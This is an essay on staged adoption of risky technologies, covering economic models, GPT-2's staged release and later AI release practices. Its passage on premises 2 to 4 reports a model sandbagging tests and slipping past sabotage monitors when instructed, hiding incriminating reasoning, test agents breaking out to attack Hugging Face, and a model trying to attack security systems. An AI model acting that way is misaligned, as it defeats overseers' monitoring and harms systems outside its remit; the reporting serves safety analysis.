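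The same split appears in their model of a carbon budget. It depends on how much one more tonne of emissions adds to the discounted damage of a catastrophe that is already certain. Suppose that emitting the tonne brings a gain of 1. If it adds only 0.5 to the damage, emitting is worthwhile even when the catastrophe is certain. Above some critical legacy, the planner then never stops emitting and is sure to trigger the catastrophe. If the tonne adds 2 to the damage instead, a planner that has already gone past QE should hold its total steady while the legacy is below 50 percent. Above 50 percent, it should take carbon out of the air as fast as it can, and put it back later if the catastrophe has not occurred.

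People who agree that a disaster may already be under way can still draw opposite conclusions, depending on whether they think withdrawal would still limit the harm. A company that recalls a faulty product can prevent many of the injuries, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread around the world.

Liski and Salanié also use the legacy to explain why Sweden imposed milder Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, and Liski and Salanié interpret this as a belief in a high legacy. Their explanation works only if lockdowns could do little to limit the damage. Otherwise, by their second theorem, the same belief would have been a reason for a stricter lockdown.

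### No repairs and no warnings

In all these models the threshold is fixed, so people can't use a hold to move it further away, for example by repairing a fault that an earlier step exposed. They also get no warning that the threshold is near before they cross it. Diekert leaves such "early warning signals" to future work.

In the reservoir example, even a small chance of a warning would justify splitting the town's step in two, because the split reduced the plan's value by only 0.15 percent. Suppose that, when the second half of the step would ruin the reservoir, a well sometimes turns brackish at the halfway level, 27.4 percent of the supply, and the town then stays at that level. Two steps would be better than one even if the well gave this warning in just one out of fifty such cases, provided it never gave a false alarm.

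## How steps can lower the total risk

The brackish well is an example of evidence that lets people stop in time. Steps can also expose faults that people can repair before going further, and they can limit the damage from a failure. How much a planner can rely on these benefits depends on the technology.

### Stopping, repairing and losing less

The earlier leap with a 20 percent risk can be split into four steps of 5.43 percent each. Suppose that whenever the next step would be fatal, there is an even chance that something goes visibly wrong at the current level, and that the society then stops for good. The first step has no warning because nobody has used the technology before it. Warnings prevent half of the disasters on the other three. The total risk falls from 20 to 12.7 percent, and in another 7.3 percent of cases the society survives but never gets the full technology.

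Steps can lower the risk by giving warning, but only if the warning comes before the fatal step and people recognise it. A wooden bridge often creaks before it breaks, but a sheet of glass gives no warning. People must also be able to stay at the level they have reached or return to a lower one.

A society that repairs faults between steps can still adopt the technology fully. If a bank's new payment software charges some people twice during a trial with a hundred customers, programmers can fix the fault before a million people use it. That fix won't prevent a different fault that appears only under heavy traffic, so repairing small failures helps prevent large ones only if they share causes. The hold between steps also has to be long enough for someone to find a remedy and check that it works.

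Steps can limit the losses from a failure even if they don't make one less likely. Suppose each of the four steps brings the technology to another quarter of a country's towns, and a failure ruins only the towns that already have it. The total chance of a failure is still 20 percent, but a failure on the first step ruins a quarter of the towns instead of all of them. On average the country loses 12.2 percent of its towns, compared with 20 percent if every town gets the technology at once. This works only if the harm stays where the technology is. A pathogen that escapes from one laboratory, for example, can infect people in every town.

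### Four steps or a three-year wait

Repair needs a closer look, because people might find the same repairs without taking any steps.

Suppose that after each successful step, people cut the risk of every remaining step by a third. The four risks are then 5.43, 3.62, 2.41 and 1.61 percent, and the total is 12.5 percent. If the steps are a year apart, the society also spends three years exposed to the background hazard.

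| Path | Total risk with no background hazard | Total risk with a background hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One leap now | 20% | 20% |
| Four steps, no repair | 20% | 22.4% |
| Four steps, each followed by repair | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Three-year wait with the same repairs, then one leap | 6.3% | 9.0% |

Four steps with repair are safer than an immediate leap if the background hazard is below about 3 percent a year. Above that, the three extra years add more risk than learning removes.

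The last row assumes that researchers would have found the same repairs in the same three years without using the technology. The society then makes the whole climb at the lowest risk, 1.61 percent for each quarter of it, whereas a society that goes in steps takes the first quarter before any repairs.

If survival is all that counts, staging beats waiting only when people learn much more from using the technology than they would from waiting. For example, if waiting alone cuts the risk by about 15 percent a year, a single leap after three years is as safe as the four steps, even though each step cuts the later risks by a third.

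If the first three steps were so small that they carried almost no risk, and people still learned as much from them, the total risk would be 9 percent, the same as for the wait. A planner would then want every step except the last to be tiny. In practice, people usually learn less from a smaller trial, and the benefit of tiny steps depends heavily on how much less.

The society that goes in steps also benefits from the technology along the way. It has a quarter of the technology in the first year, half in the second and three quarters in the third. If the benefits are proportional to the level, it gets on average about 1.3 years' worth of the full benefit while the waiting society gets none. If waiting would have produced the same repairs, going in steps adds 6 percentage points of risk. The early benefits outweigh this added risk if a disaster would destroy less than about 22 years' worth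 of the full benefit. That may well be true for a company trying out new software, but it is not true for humanity when the disaster is extinction.

### What economists assume about learning

Economists who have modelled gradual AI adoption disagree about how fast it should go, largely because they assume that information comes from different sources. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires people to scale the technology up, from learning by waiting, which requires only time.

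Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn whether a technology is dangerous only by waiting. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, and each sector using the technology by then may be unable to switch back. The number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect the chance of a disaster, its timing, or the speed of learning. Gradual adoption therefore helps only because fewer sectors are stuck with the new technology if a disaster comes.

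A sector should switch once its gain today exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

*Q_O* and *Q_N* are the quality of the old and new technology, *g_O* and *g_N* are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate if one is, and η is the chance of getting stuck. The bracket is the discounted loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage per unit of quality and ρ is the discount rate. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls, and sectors switch in order of how much damage they would suffer.

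In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average, and it would leave half of the sectors using the technology stuck with it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. Under the rule, no sector should switch in the first 18 years, by which time the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to about 9 percent. Sectors should then switch in stages.

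If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the first sectors switch after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology does more damage when misused. More of its total benefit also comes in the distant future, so a delay sacrifices relatively little of it.

These dates depend heavily on figures that nobody knows. The model also assumes that the technology can't harm a sector that hasn't adopted it. This is reasonable for a school that might get stuck with software that harms learning, one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, but not for a disaster that reaches everyone.

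*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes learning by doing instead. Gans argues that laboratory tests can identify a system's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour once it is widely used. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first of his model's two periods equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so a trial in a tenth of the economy would have a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm.

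Suppose first that people can give the technology up again. Let *b* be the benefit per unit of use, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and *w* the weight on the second period. Full adoption in the first period is worthwhile if

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which people enjoy only if the technology has proved harmless. With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, the planner should adopt fully up to a 39 percent probability of harm. Without any learning, the limit would be 25 percent. (The 2024 manuscript gives a formula for the limit with a sign error, which would make it 61 percent.)

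No partial step is ever best in this case, because a planner who will learn by using the technology, and can withdraw it afterwards, learns most by giving it to everyone. Learning by doing can therefore be a reason to introduce the technology all at once.

In Gans's model, a partial first step makes sense when adoption is irreversible. With the same figures and a 20 percent probability of harm, the chance to learn makes the planner more cautious. It starts with 69 percent of the economy instead of all of it, and adds the rest if no harm appears. At a 28 percent probability of harm, the planner would adopt nothing without the chance to learn, but with it starts with 42 percent.

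Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and study. His planner can accept heavy damage in the first period to gain information, but not if that damage could be fatal.

The large first steps also depend on his assumption that the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first few users reveal the most. If a developer releases an algorithm to *m* people, the chance of getting useful information is

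π(m) = (m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test on 1 percent of κ has a 10 percent chance of producing the information. In Gans's model a trial with 1 percent of the economy would have a 1 percent chance.

Small tests are now worthwhile even though the developer can withdraw the algorithm. If the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm, the planner releases it to everyone at once. Otherwise the planner tests it on a limited group of

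m* = κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

people, up to a maximum of κ. *N* is the whole population, and Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the net cost of letting one more person use the algorithm now. Suppose that α is 0.5, that Λ is 0.4, and that certainty would require the whole population. The best test then covers 4 percent of people and has a 20 percent chance of producing the information.

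A developer who ignores most of the harm to others, or is too optimistic about it, tests on more people than this. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first decide whether to permit a full release or require a test, and later use the test results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. They consider Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the model Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, a recent example of a limited test.

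### When people need both use and time

An owner of a new kind of boiler may need years to find out how often it breaks down. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models technologies like this. In the model, adoption is irreversible and each adopter keeps producing information for the others. People therefore learn both by doing and by waiting, and they learn faster when there are more adopters.

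A planner has a reason to add adopters early, since they speed up learning for every later decision, and a reason to wait, since people who adopt later will know more. The best policy lets adoption rise further only when confidence that the technology is good reaches a set level. After bad news, adoption stops rising, but society keeps learning from those who have already adopted. More people adopt when confidence reaches a new high, so the length of a pause depends on what people learn during it.

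In Laiho and colleagues' simulations, adoption follows an S-shaped path if the technology is good. It starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from, then speeds up as information arrives faster. It slows again near the end because the remaining people gain less from the technology and have more reason to wait for certainty.

If the technology is bad, some people will still have adopted it by mistake, because early results can look good by luck. Laiho and colleagues' formula for the final level of adoption implies that, starting from a confidence of *x₀*, the chance of reaching a higher confidence *c* in a bad technology is

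x₀(1 − c) / (c(1 − x₀))

Suppose a society is initially 80 percent sure that a technology is good. Adopting it at once would carry a 20 percent chance of adopting a bad technology. If the society instead moves in steps and requires 95 percent confidence before the last one, it has a 21 percent chance of taking that step when the technology is bad. Requiring 99 percent confidence lowers this to 4 percent. Because the technology has only a 20 percent chance of being bad, the overall chance of fully adopting a bad one is about 4 percent with the lower standard and 0.8 percent with the higher one.

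The formula shows how much a steady flow of evidence can help. In this model, a bad technology causes losses for its adopters, and others learn from those losses. Society would get no such evidence from a danger that did nothing until it killed everyone.

Without a planner, people in this model adopt too slowly, because each would rather learn from someone else's purchase. Better information widens the gap between this outcome and the planner's. As the signals become very precise, learning becomes arbitrarily fast under the planner's policy but stays slow among individuals, because nobody wants to go first. Acemoglu and Lensman, by contrast, conclude that firms adopt too fast, because the firms in their model ignore part of the damage they do to others. A market may well have both problems, in which case whether adoption is too slow or too fast depends on which problem is larger.

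In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, Guerreiro and colleagues, and Laiho and colleagues, the planner stages exposure to the technology, not its capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's technology grows more powerful, but at a fixed rate that the planner can't change. None of these four models covers a planner who tries a weak system to decide whether to build a stronger one. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the rising level can represent development as well as deployment, and what people learn as it rises can lead them to stop. But what each level reveals is an assumption of the model, so it doesn't show how much a weak system would reveal about a stronger one.

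### Reforming an economy in stages

When governments in Eastern Europe replaced planned economies with markets, they had to choose between reforming gradually and reforming all at once, in a "big bang". *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) compares the two approaches when nobody knows how the reforms will turn out, and finds that a gradual package may be easier to start.

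One reason is that people lose less by reversing a small reform than a large one, a point also made in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*. Suppose voters think a full reform has a 40 percent chance of bringing them a gain of 10, and that otherwise they will want to reverse it. Reversing the whole package brings a loss of 8, so they expect to lose 0.8 on average and vote against it. If the first half of the reform shows whether the whole will work, and reversing that half brings a loss of only 2, they expect to gain 2.8 and vote in favour, even though the reform is just as likely to fail.

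Dewatripont and Roland also argue that a government should order its reforms so that the workers and firms that gain from each one will support the next. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that gradual reform may become harder to reverse because it encourages firms to invest.

Early steps that produce evidence also produce people with an interest in ignoring it. This is an advantage for a reformer who is sure of the goal, but a danger for a society that takes steps to find out whether it should stop. Easy reversal is therefore most valuable early on, and a planner who relies on it should not expect it to last through the whole transition.

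The usual objection to gradual reform is that part of a reform can fail even when the whole would have worked. Dewatripont and Roland (1996), in *Transition as a process of large‐scale institutional change*, include such interactions between reforms among the factors that affect the choice between gradual and all-at-once reform. Suppose a government lets steelworks choose their customers but still limits what tractor factories may pay for steel. Other buyers outbid the tractor factories, which then stand idle. Voters may conclude that markets don't work, when the factories are idle because the government freed only one side of the market.

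In the voting example, such a failure would remove much of the advantage of going gradually, because the voters would lose 2 by reversing a reform that would have brought them 10. A partial reform can also make the full reform look better than it is, if a government starts with the industries where reform is easiest and takes their success as evidence about the rest.

Small trials of AI can also make it look more or less harmful than it turns out to be. Gans points out that generative AI may at first make students harder to assess and weaken their motivation, but could later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide release.

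## The argument for iterative deployment of AI

AI companies have been releasing their systems in stages since 2019. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this a general policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches what people do with it, and uses the lessons to make the next one safer before releasing it. OpenAI's reasons for the policy and its way of carrying it out have both changed over the years.

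### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which could write about a page of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version instead, and said the decision was an experiment and might be wrong.

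By May the experiment had become a plan for "staged release". OpenAI would publish larger and larger versions, with time after each for people to assess the model and see what its release had done. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

| Release in 2019 | Size | What else OpenAI did at that stage |
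|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes, and shared the two largest models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI had trained the largest model before it released the smallest. The release was therefore capability staging only for the public, and it could not have protected anyone from a model that was dangerous to build.

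Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found some talk there of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by May, and the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. Skilled groups, such as those working for states, were much harder to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups might be misusing the model undetected.

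OpenAI's partners tested the larger models before release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest model. This is useful evidence about the size of the step between models, but it came from showing people the largest model's text, which OpenAI could have done without releasing any of the smaller models.

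Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and found that the copies could produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

OpenAI also released the model before it could reliably detect the model's text. In August, it had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Its November detector was about 95 percent accurate. If one forum post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector errs on 5 percent of both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 that people wrote. About five out of six flagged posts are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not good enough to use alone.

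By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November (Nagel, 2019, *OpenAI Language Model Update*), others had released larger language models. OpenAI said it still kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

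*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to later models. Outside testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

### From buying time to learning through release

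In 2023 OpenAI extended the argument from one model to the whole path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. It also lets society and AI "co-evolve" while the stakes are still fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI wanted to learn by deploying less powerful versions and avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

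Scott Alexander restates the case in the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, saying that people can prepare better for superintelligence if events move gradually and they have concrete AIs to think about.

OpenAI qualified its argument in two ways that weaken it. It expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly. If so, most of the experience would come from the least dangerous period. It also conceded that deployment might at some point do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race, and said it would then change its plans significantly.

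OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, bases the argument on a change in how OpenAI expects AGI to arrive. OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

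The post gives GPT-2 as an example of the older approach. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected that this misrepresented the history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of the caution assumed AGI would arrive suddenly. The 2019 documents support him. They discuss spam, fake news and impersonation, and the May plan was already to release, observe and release again.

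Brundage was mainly worried about the burden of proof. If GPT-2 was an example of needless caution, developers may conclude that they should keep releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a "very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI. If GPT-2 was instead an early case of iterative deployment, then the pauses between releases are part of the method, and a developer who drops them has changed the policy. Brundage's reading of the post is easier to understand from another wording of it, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, which calls the earlier caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems.

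Elsewhere the post is more careful, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For riskier models, OpenAI might restrict access to trusted users, or keep the AI in-house and release only the tools it develops. In a later post, OpenAI added that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. On this view, developers have to learn enough from iterative deployment before they reach superintelligence, because they should not release a superintelligence to find out whether they can control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a real chance of extinction is a reason to wait instead.

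### Restricted releases in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were again holding back their strongest systems, this time mainly because of their cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026), while OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber more widely, to groups such as government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, from Futurum Group, points out that Google has a similar programme, and that the systems businesses can buy are therefore a step behind those the laboratories have.

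GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

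On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Daybreak and ChatGPT versions both blocked the most advanced cyber functions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. OpenAI at first reserved those functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defensive work.

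The release therefore had two schedules. Most of Astra's abilities went from selected organisations to the paying public within days, hardly enough time to learn much from the first users. Only the cyber functions were held back longer.

About nine weeks later, on 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Each GPT-2 stage had lasted longer, about three months. OpenAI offered the new model first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive security testing, and added stricter identity checks and more monitoring. It claimed that the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

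### The argument in six premises

OpenAI argues that society is safer if developers release a series of working systems on the way to a very powerful one than if they spend the same time testing in private. It has not set out this argument as a list of premises, but the argument seems to depend on the six below.

**1. The failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones.**

This premise concerns capability staging, because a fix carries over to the next model only if the two models' failures share causes. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often and change little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be that similar.

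The premise is false if stronger systems fail in ways that weaker ones cannot, for instance because only the stronger ones can mislead their testers. It can also be partly true. In the earlier four-step example, repairs lowered the total risk from 20 to 12.5 percent. If only half of the danger at each step is of a kind that earlier repairs can reduce, the total is 16.3 percent. There was a small sign of this problem with GPT-2. Detectors trained on text from smaller models did worse on text from larger ones, though detectors trained on text from larger models worked well on text from smaller ones.

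**2. Failures appear while people can still correct them.**

Both kinds of staging depend on problems appearing early. In exposure staging, harm must appear among the early users before everyone else has the system. In capability staging, a fault must appear in a system that is still too weak to cause a disaster or stop people from correcting it.

The premise fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the hold lasts, or if someone hides it. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums in 2019 could find careless amateurs but not a competent intelligence service. Newer models may themselves leave less evidence. Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. When testers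 instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade. Still, a fall in recorded failures is weaker evidence of safety if failures have also become harder to detect.

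**3. Each release exposes few enough people to limit the loss.**

Exposure staging depends on this premise, and developers have lost control of exposure before. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a "low-key research preview", some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. That same year, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the files that make up the model) later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Once people have copied the weights, a company can no longer withdraw the model by closing its hosted service.

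A small release does not limit the loss if the harm spreads beyond the users or begins in the laboratory. OpenAI accepts that a model like Astra could take harmful unauthorised actions both during internal development and after release. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be in an isolated test broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI took days to find out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

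Keeping a release small also makes it less likely to reveal a fault. If a fault would affect one organisation in a hundred, a trial with 50 organisations has about a 39 percent chance of including at least one affected organisation. With 500 organisations, the chance is more than 99 percent. A developer who relies on exposure staging therefore has to choose between a tighter limit on the damage and a better chance of finding the fault.

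**4. Developers finish the repair before the next step.**

This applies to both the next model and the next group of users. It is false if the next step comes on a fixed schedule, or if a rival's release brings it forward. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Astra reached the wider public only a few days after its first users, which is too little time for such research. OpenAI also released the full GPT-2 before finishing its detector, although the model was too weak for this to have obvious consequences.

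OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a better example. It built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. That suggests the repair worked, at least for failures close to the original one. But the original failure occurred in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI didn't learn this lesson by releasing a model to customers.

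**5. The developer can stop.**

Observation reduces the risk only if bad results can change what happens next. In exposure staging, stopping means withdrawing a system or refusing to give it to more people, which is possible for a hosted model but not for published weights. In capability staging, it means not building the stronger model. The condition is not met if the developer cannot afford to stop, or if others build the system anyway.

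During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plan to publish the largest model. Neither changed the plan, so the release never tested whether OpenAI would stop. By the end, stopping would have achieved little, because others could replicate the model. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, and in September its chief scientist wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He added that broader interventions were required. In another post, OpenAI called for a way to slow frontier development jointly, so that safety work and society's defences could keep pace.

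**6. Society adapts as well as the developer.**

A company can change its model, but it cannot retrain teachers, rewrite laws or repair every hospital's computers. OpenAI claims that people won't do these things in time unless they have used weaker systems first. In 2019 it hoped the delay would help the public get used to mistrusting what they read "a little more". A school that has already received essays written by a weak language model, for example, has at least begun to think about how to examine students who can use a strong one.

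This premise mainly concerns exposure staging, because people need to encounter a system before they can adapt to it. But successive systems must also advance slowly enough for people to catch up. The premise is false if institutions need more time than the holds allow, or if they prepare for weaknesses that the next model no longer has.

Iterative deployment also conflicts with keeping exposure small, because the public gets almost no experience of a model that only 50 organisations may use. A restricted release can still help others adapt if the people with access do protective work on everyone's behalf. OpenAI officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and the flaws had been reported and patched. People who use Firefox benefit from those repairs without using the model. But some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak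 Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use openly available models with the safeguards removed.

People can also learn about a stronger system without access to it. In May 2019, six months before releasing the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI published hundreds of thousands of text samples from each size of GPT-2 so that others could study bias and how to detect generated text. The samples could not show how people would use the model, but they let outsiders prepare for the text it would produce. The case for full public release is therefore stronger for harms that depend on people's habits than for faults that a few researchers can find.

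### Release also informs competitors

The main objection on the argument's own terms is that a release also shows competitors that a new ability is possible and that customers will pay for it, so they may hurry to match it. OpenAI recognised this danger in 2023. A company that releases a weak model to give society time to adapt may shorten the time before someone builds a strong one.

GPT-2 is mixed evidence. Several groups replicated it within months, but OpenAI had announced the model's abilities in February, and some of them might have built similar systems anyway. Other developers also copied the staged release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, held back the larger versions of their own text generator, GROVER. A careful release may slow the race a little if competitors follow its example.

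The objection is most serious when repair takes time. Suppose that, in the four-step example, competition halves the length of each hold and developers complete only half as much repair, so each hold cuts later risks by a sixth instead of a third. The total risk is then 15.8 percent instead of 12.5 percent. Developers still learn something from a release, but when deciding whether to release, they have to weigh those lessons against the safety work they could have done in the lost months.

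## Controlling the speed of the transition

A developer that cuts its repairs short to keep up with a competitor is moving faster than it would choose to. Some people think this speed is the main danger, more than the date or number of steps of the transition. Whether slowing down makes a transition safer depends on how steeply the yearly danger rises with speed.

### When slowing down helps

Suppose a society moves at a steady speed *v* along a path of length *L*, so that the transition takes L/v years. During that time the transition itself causes disaster at a yearly rate of k · v^a. Here *k* is the yearly hazard at a speed of 1, and the exponent *a* describes how the hazard responds to speed. Over L/v years this adds up to kL · v^(a−1). The background hazard *h* adds hL/v, which gives a total of

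H(v) = kL · v^(a−1) + hL/v

and a chance of coming through of exp(−H).

If *a* is 0, the yearly hazard is the same at any speed. This is a state risk, so it is a reason to hurry. If *a* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the transition contributes *kL* at any speed, as in the minefield. Slowing down then only adds background hazard.

Slowing down reduces the transition's own risk only if *a* is above 1. It could be above 1 if people can deal with only so many problems at once. For example, a fire brigade that can easily handle seven fires spread over seven weeks may be unable to save the town if all seven break out in one night.

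When *a* is above 1, there is a best speed. Setting the slope of H to zero gives

v^a = h / (k(a − 1))

The table below shows the chance of surviving the transition for a path of length 1, with *k* at 0.4 and a background hazard of 1 percent a year. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

| Time taken to cross | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 67% | 45% |
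| 1 year | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 6.3 years | 34% | 63% | 88% |
| 20 years | 14% | 55% | 80% |

With an exponent of 2, the best crossing takes about 6.3 years and succeeds 88 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a one-year crossing. A planner who chose that speed when the exponent was 0.5 would have a 34 percent chance of success.

Even with an exponent of 2, a transition can be too slow, as the last row shows. At the best speed, half of the total risk comes from the transition and half from the background hazard. If the background hazard were 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the best crossing would take 20 years.

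The best speed varies if *k* is higher at some levels of the technology than at others, and the same formula gives the best speed at each level. With an exponent of 2, the best speed is halved on a stretch that is four times as dangerous. Stopping and starting without such a reason adds risk. A society that stands still for 5.3 years and then crosses in one year also takes 6.3 years, but its chance is 63 percent instead of 88 percent.

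If safety work needs only time, crossing later is better than crossing more slowly, as waiting was better than taking steps in the earlier four-step example. Suppose the exponent is 1 but preparation lowers *k* by 10 percent a year. The best steady climb then takes about 11 years and succeeds 70 percent of the time, while waiting 14 years and then crossing quickly succeeds 79 percent.

### Whether faster progress can be safer

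Faster technological progress overall may be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first treat existential risk as a state risk, which depends on the current level of technology, so faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. If the risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough for survival to be possible, accelerating progress lowers the total risk. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping permanently at a level that still carries some risk also makes catastrophe certain eventually.

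They then add a planner who can sacrifice some consumption for safety. A poor society sacrifices little, but a richer one values its future more and misses the extra consumption less. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, and faster progress brings the safer period closer. In their simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1 percent, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

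This result does not carry over directly to step risk, which they call transition risk. For that they use a yearly hazard of

c · A^α · v^ζ · x^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *v* its speed of improvement and *x* the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. The constant *c* sets the scale, while α and β say how the hazard responds to *A* and *x*. The exponent ζ does the same job as *a* above. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1.

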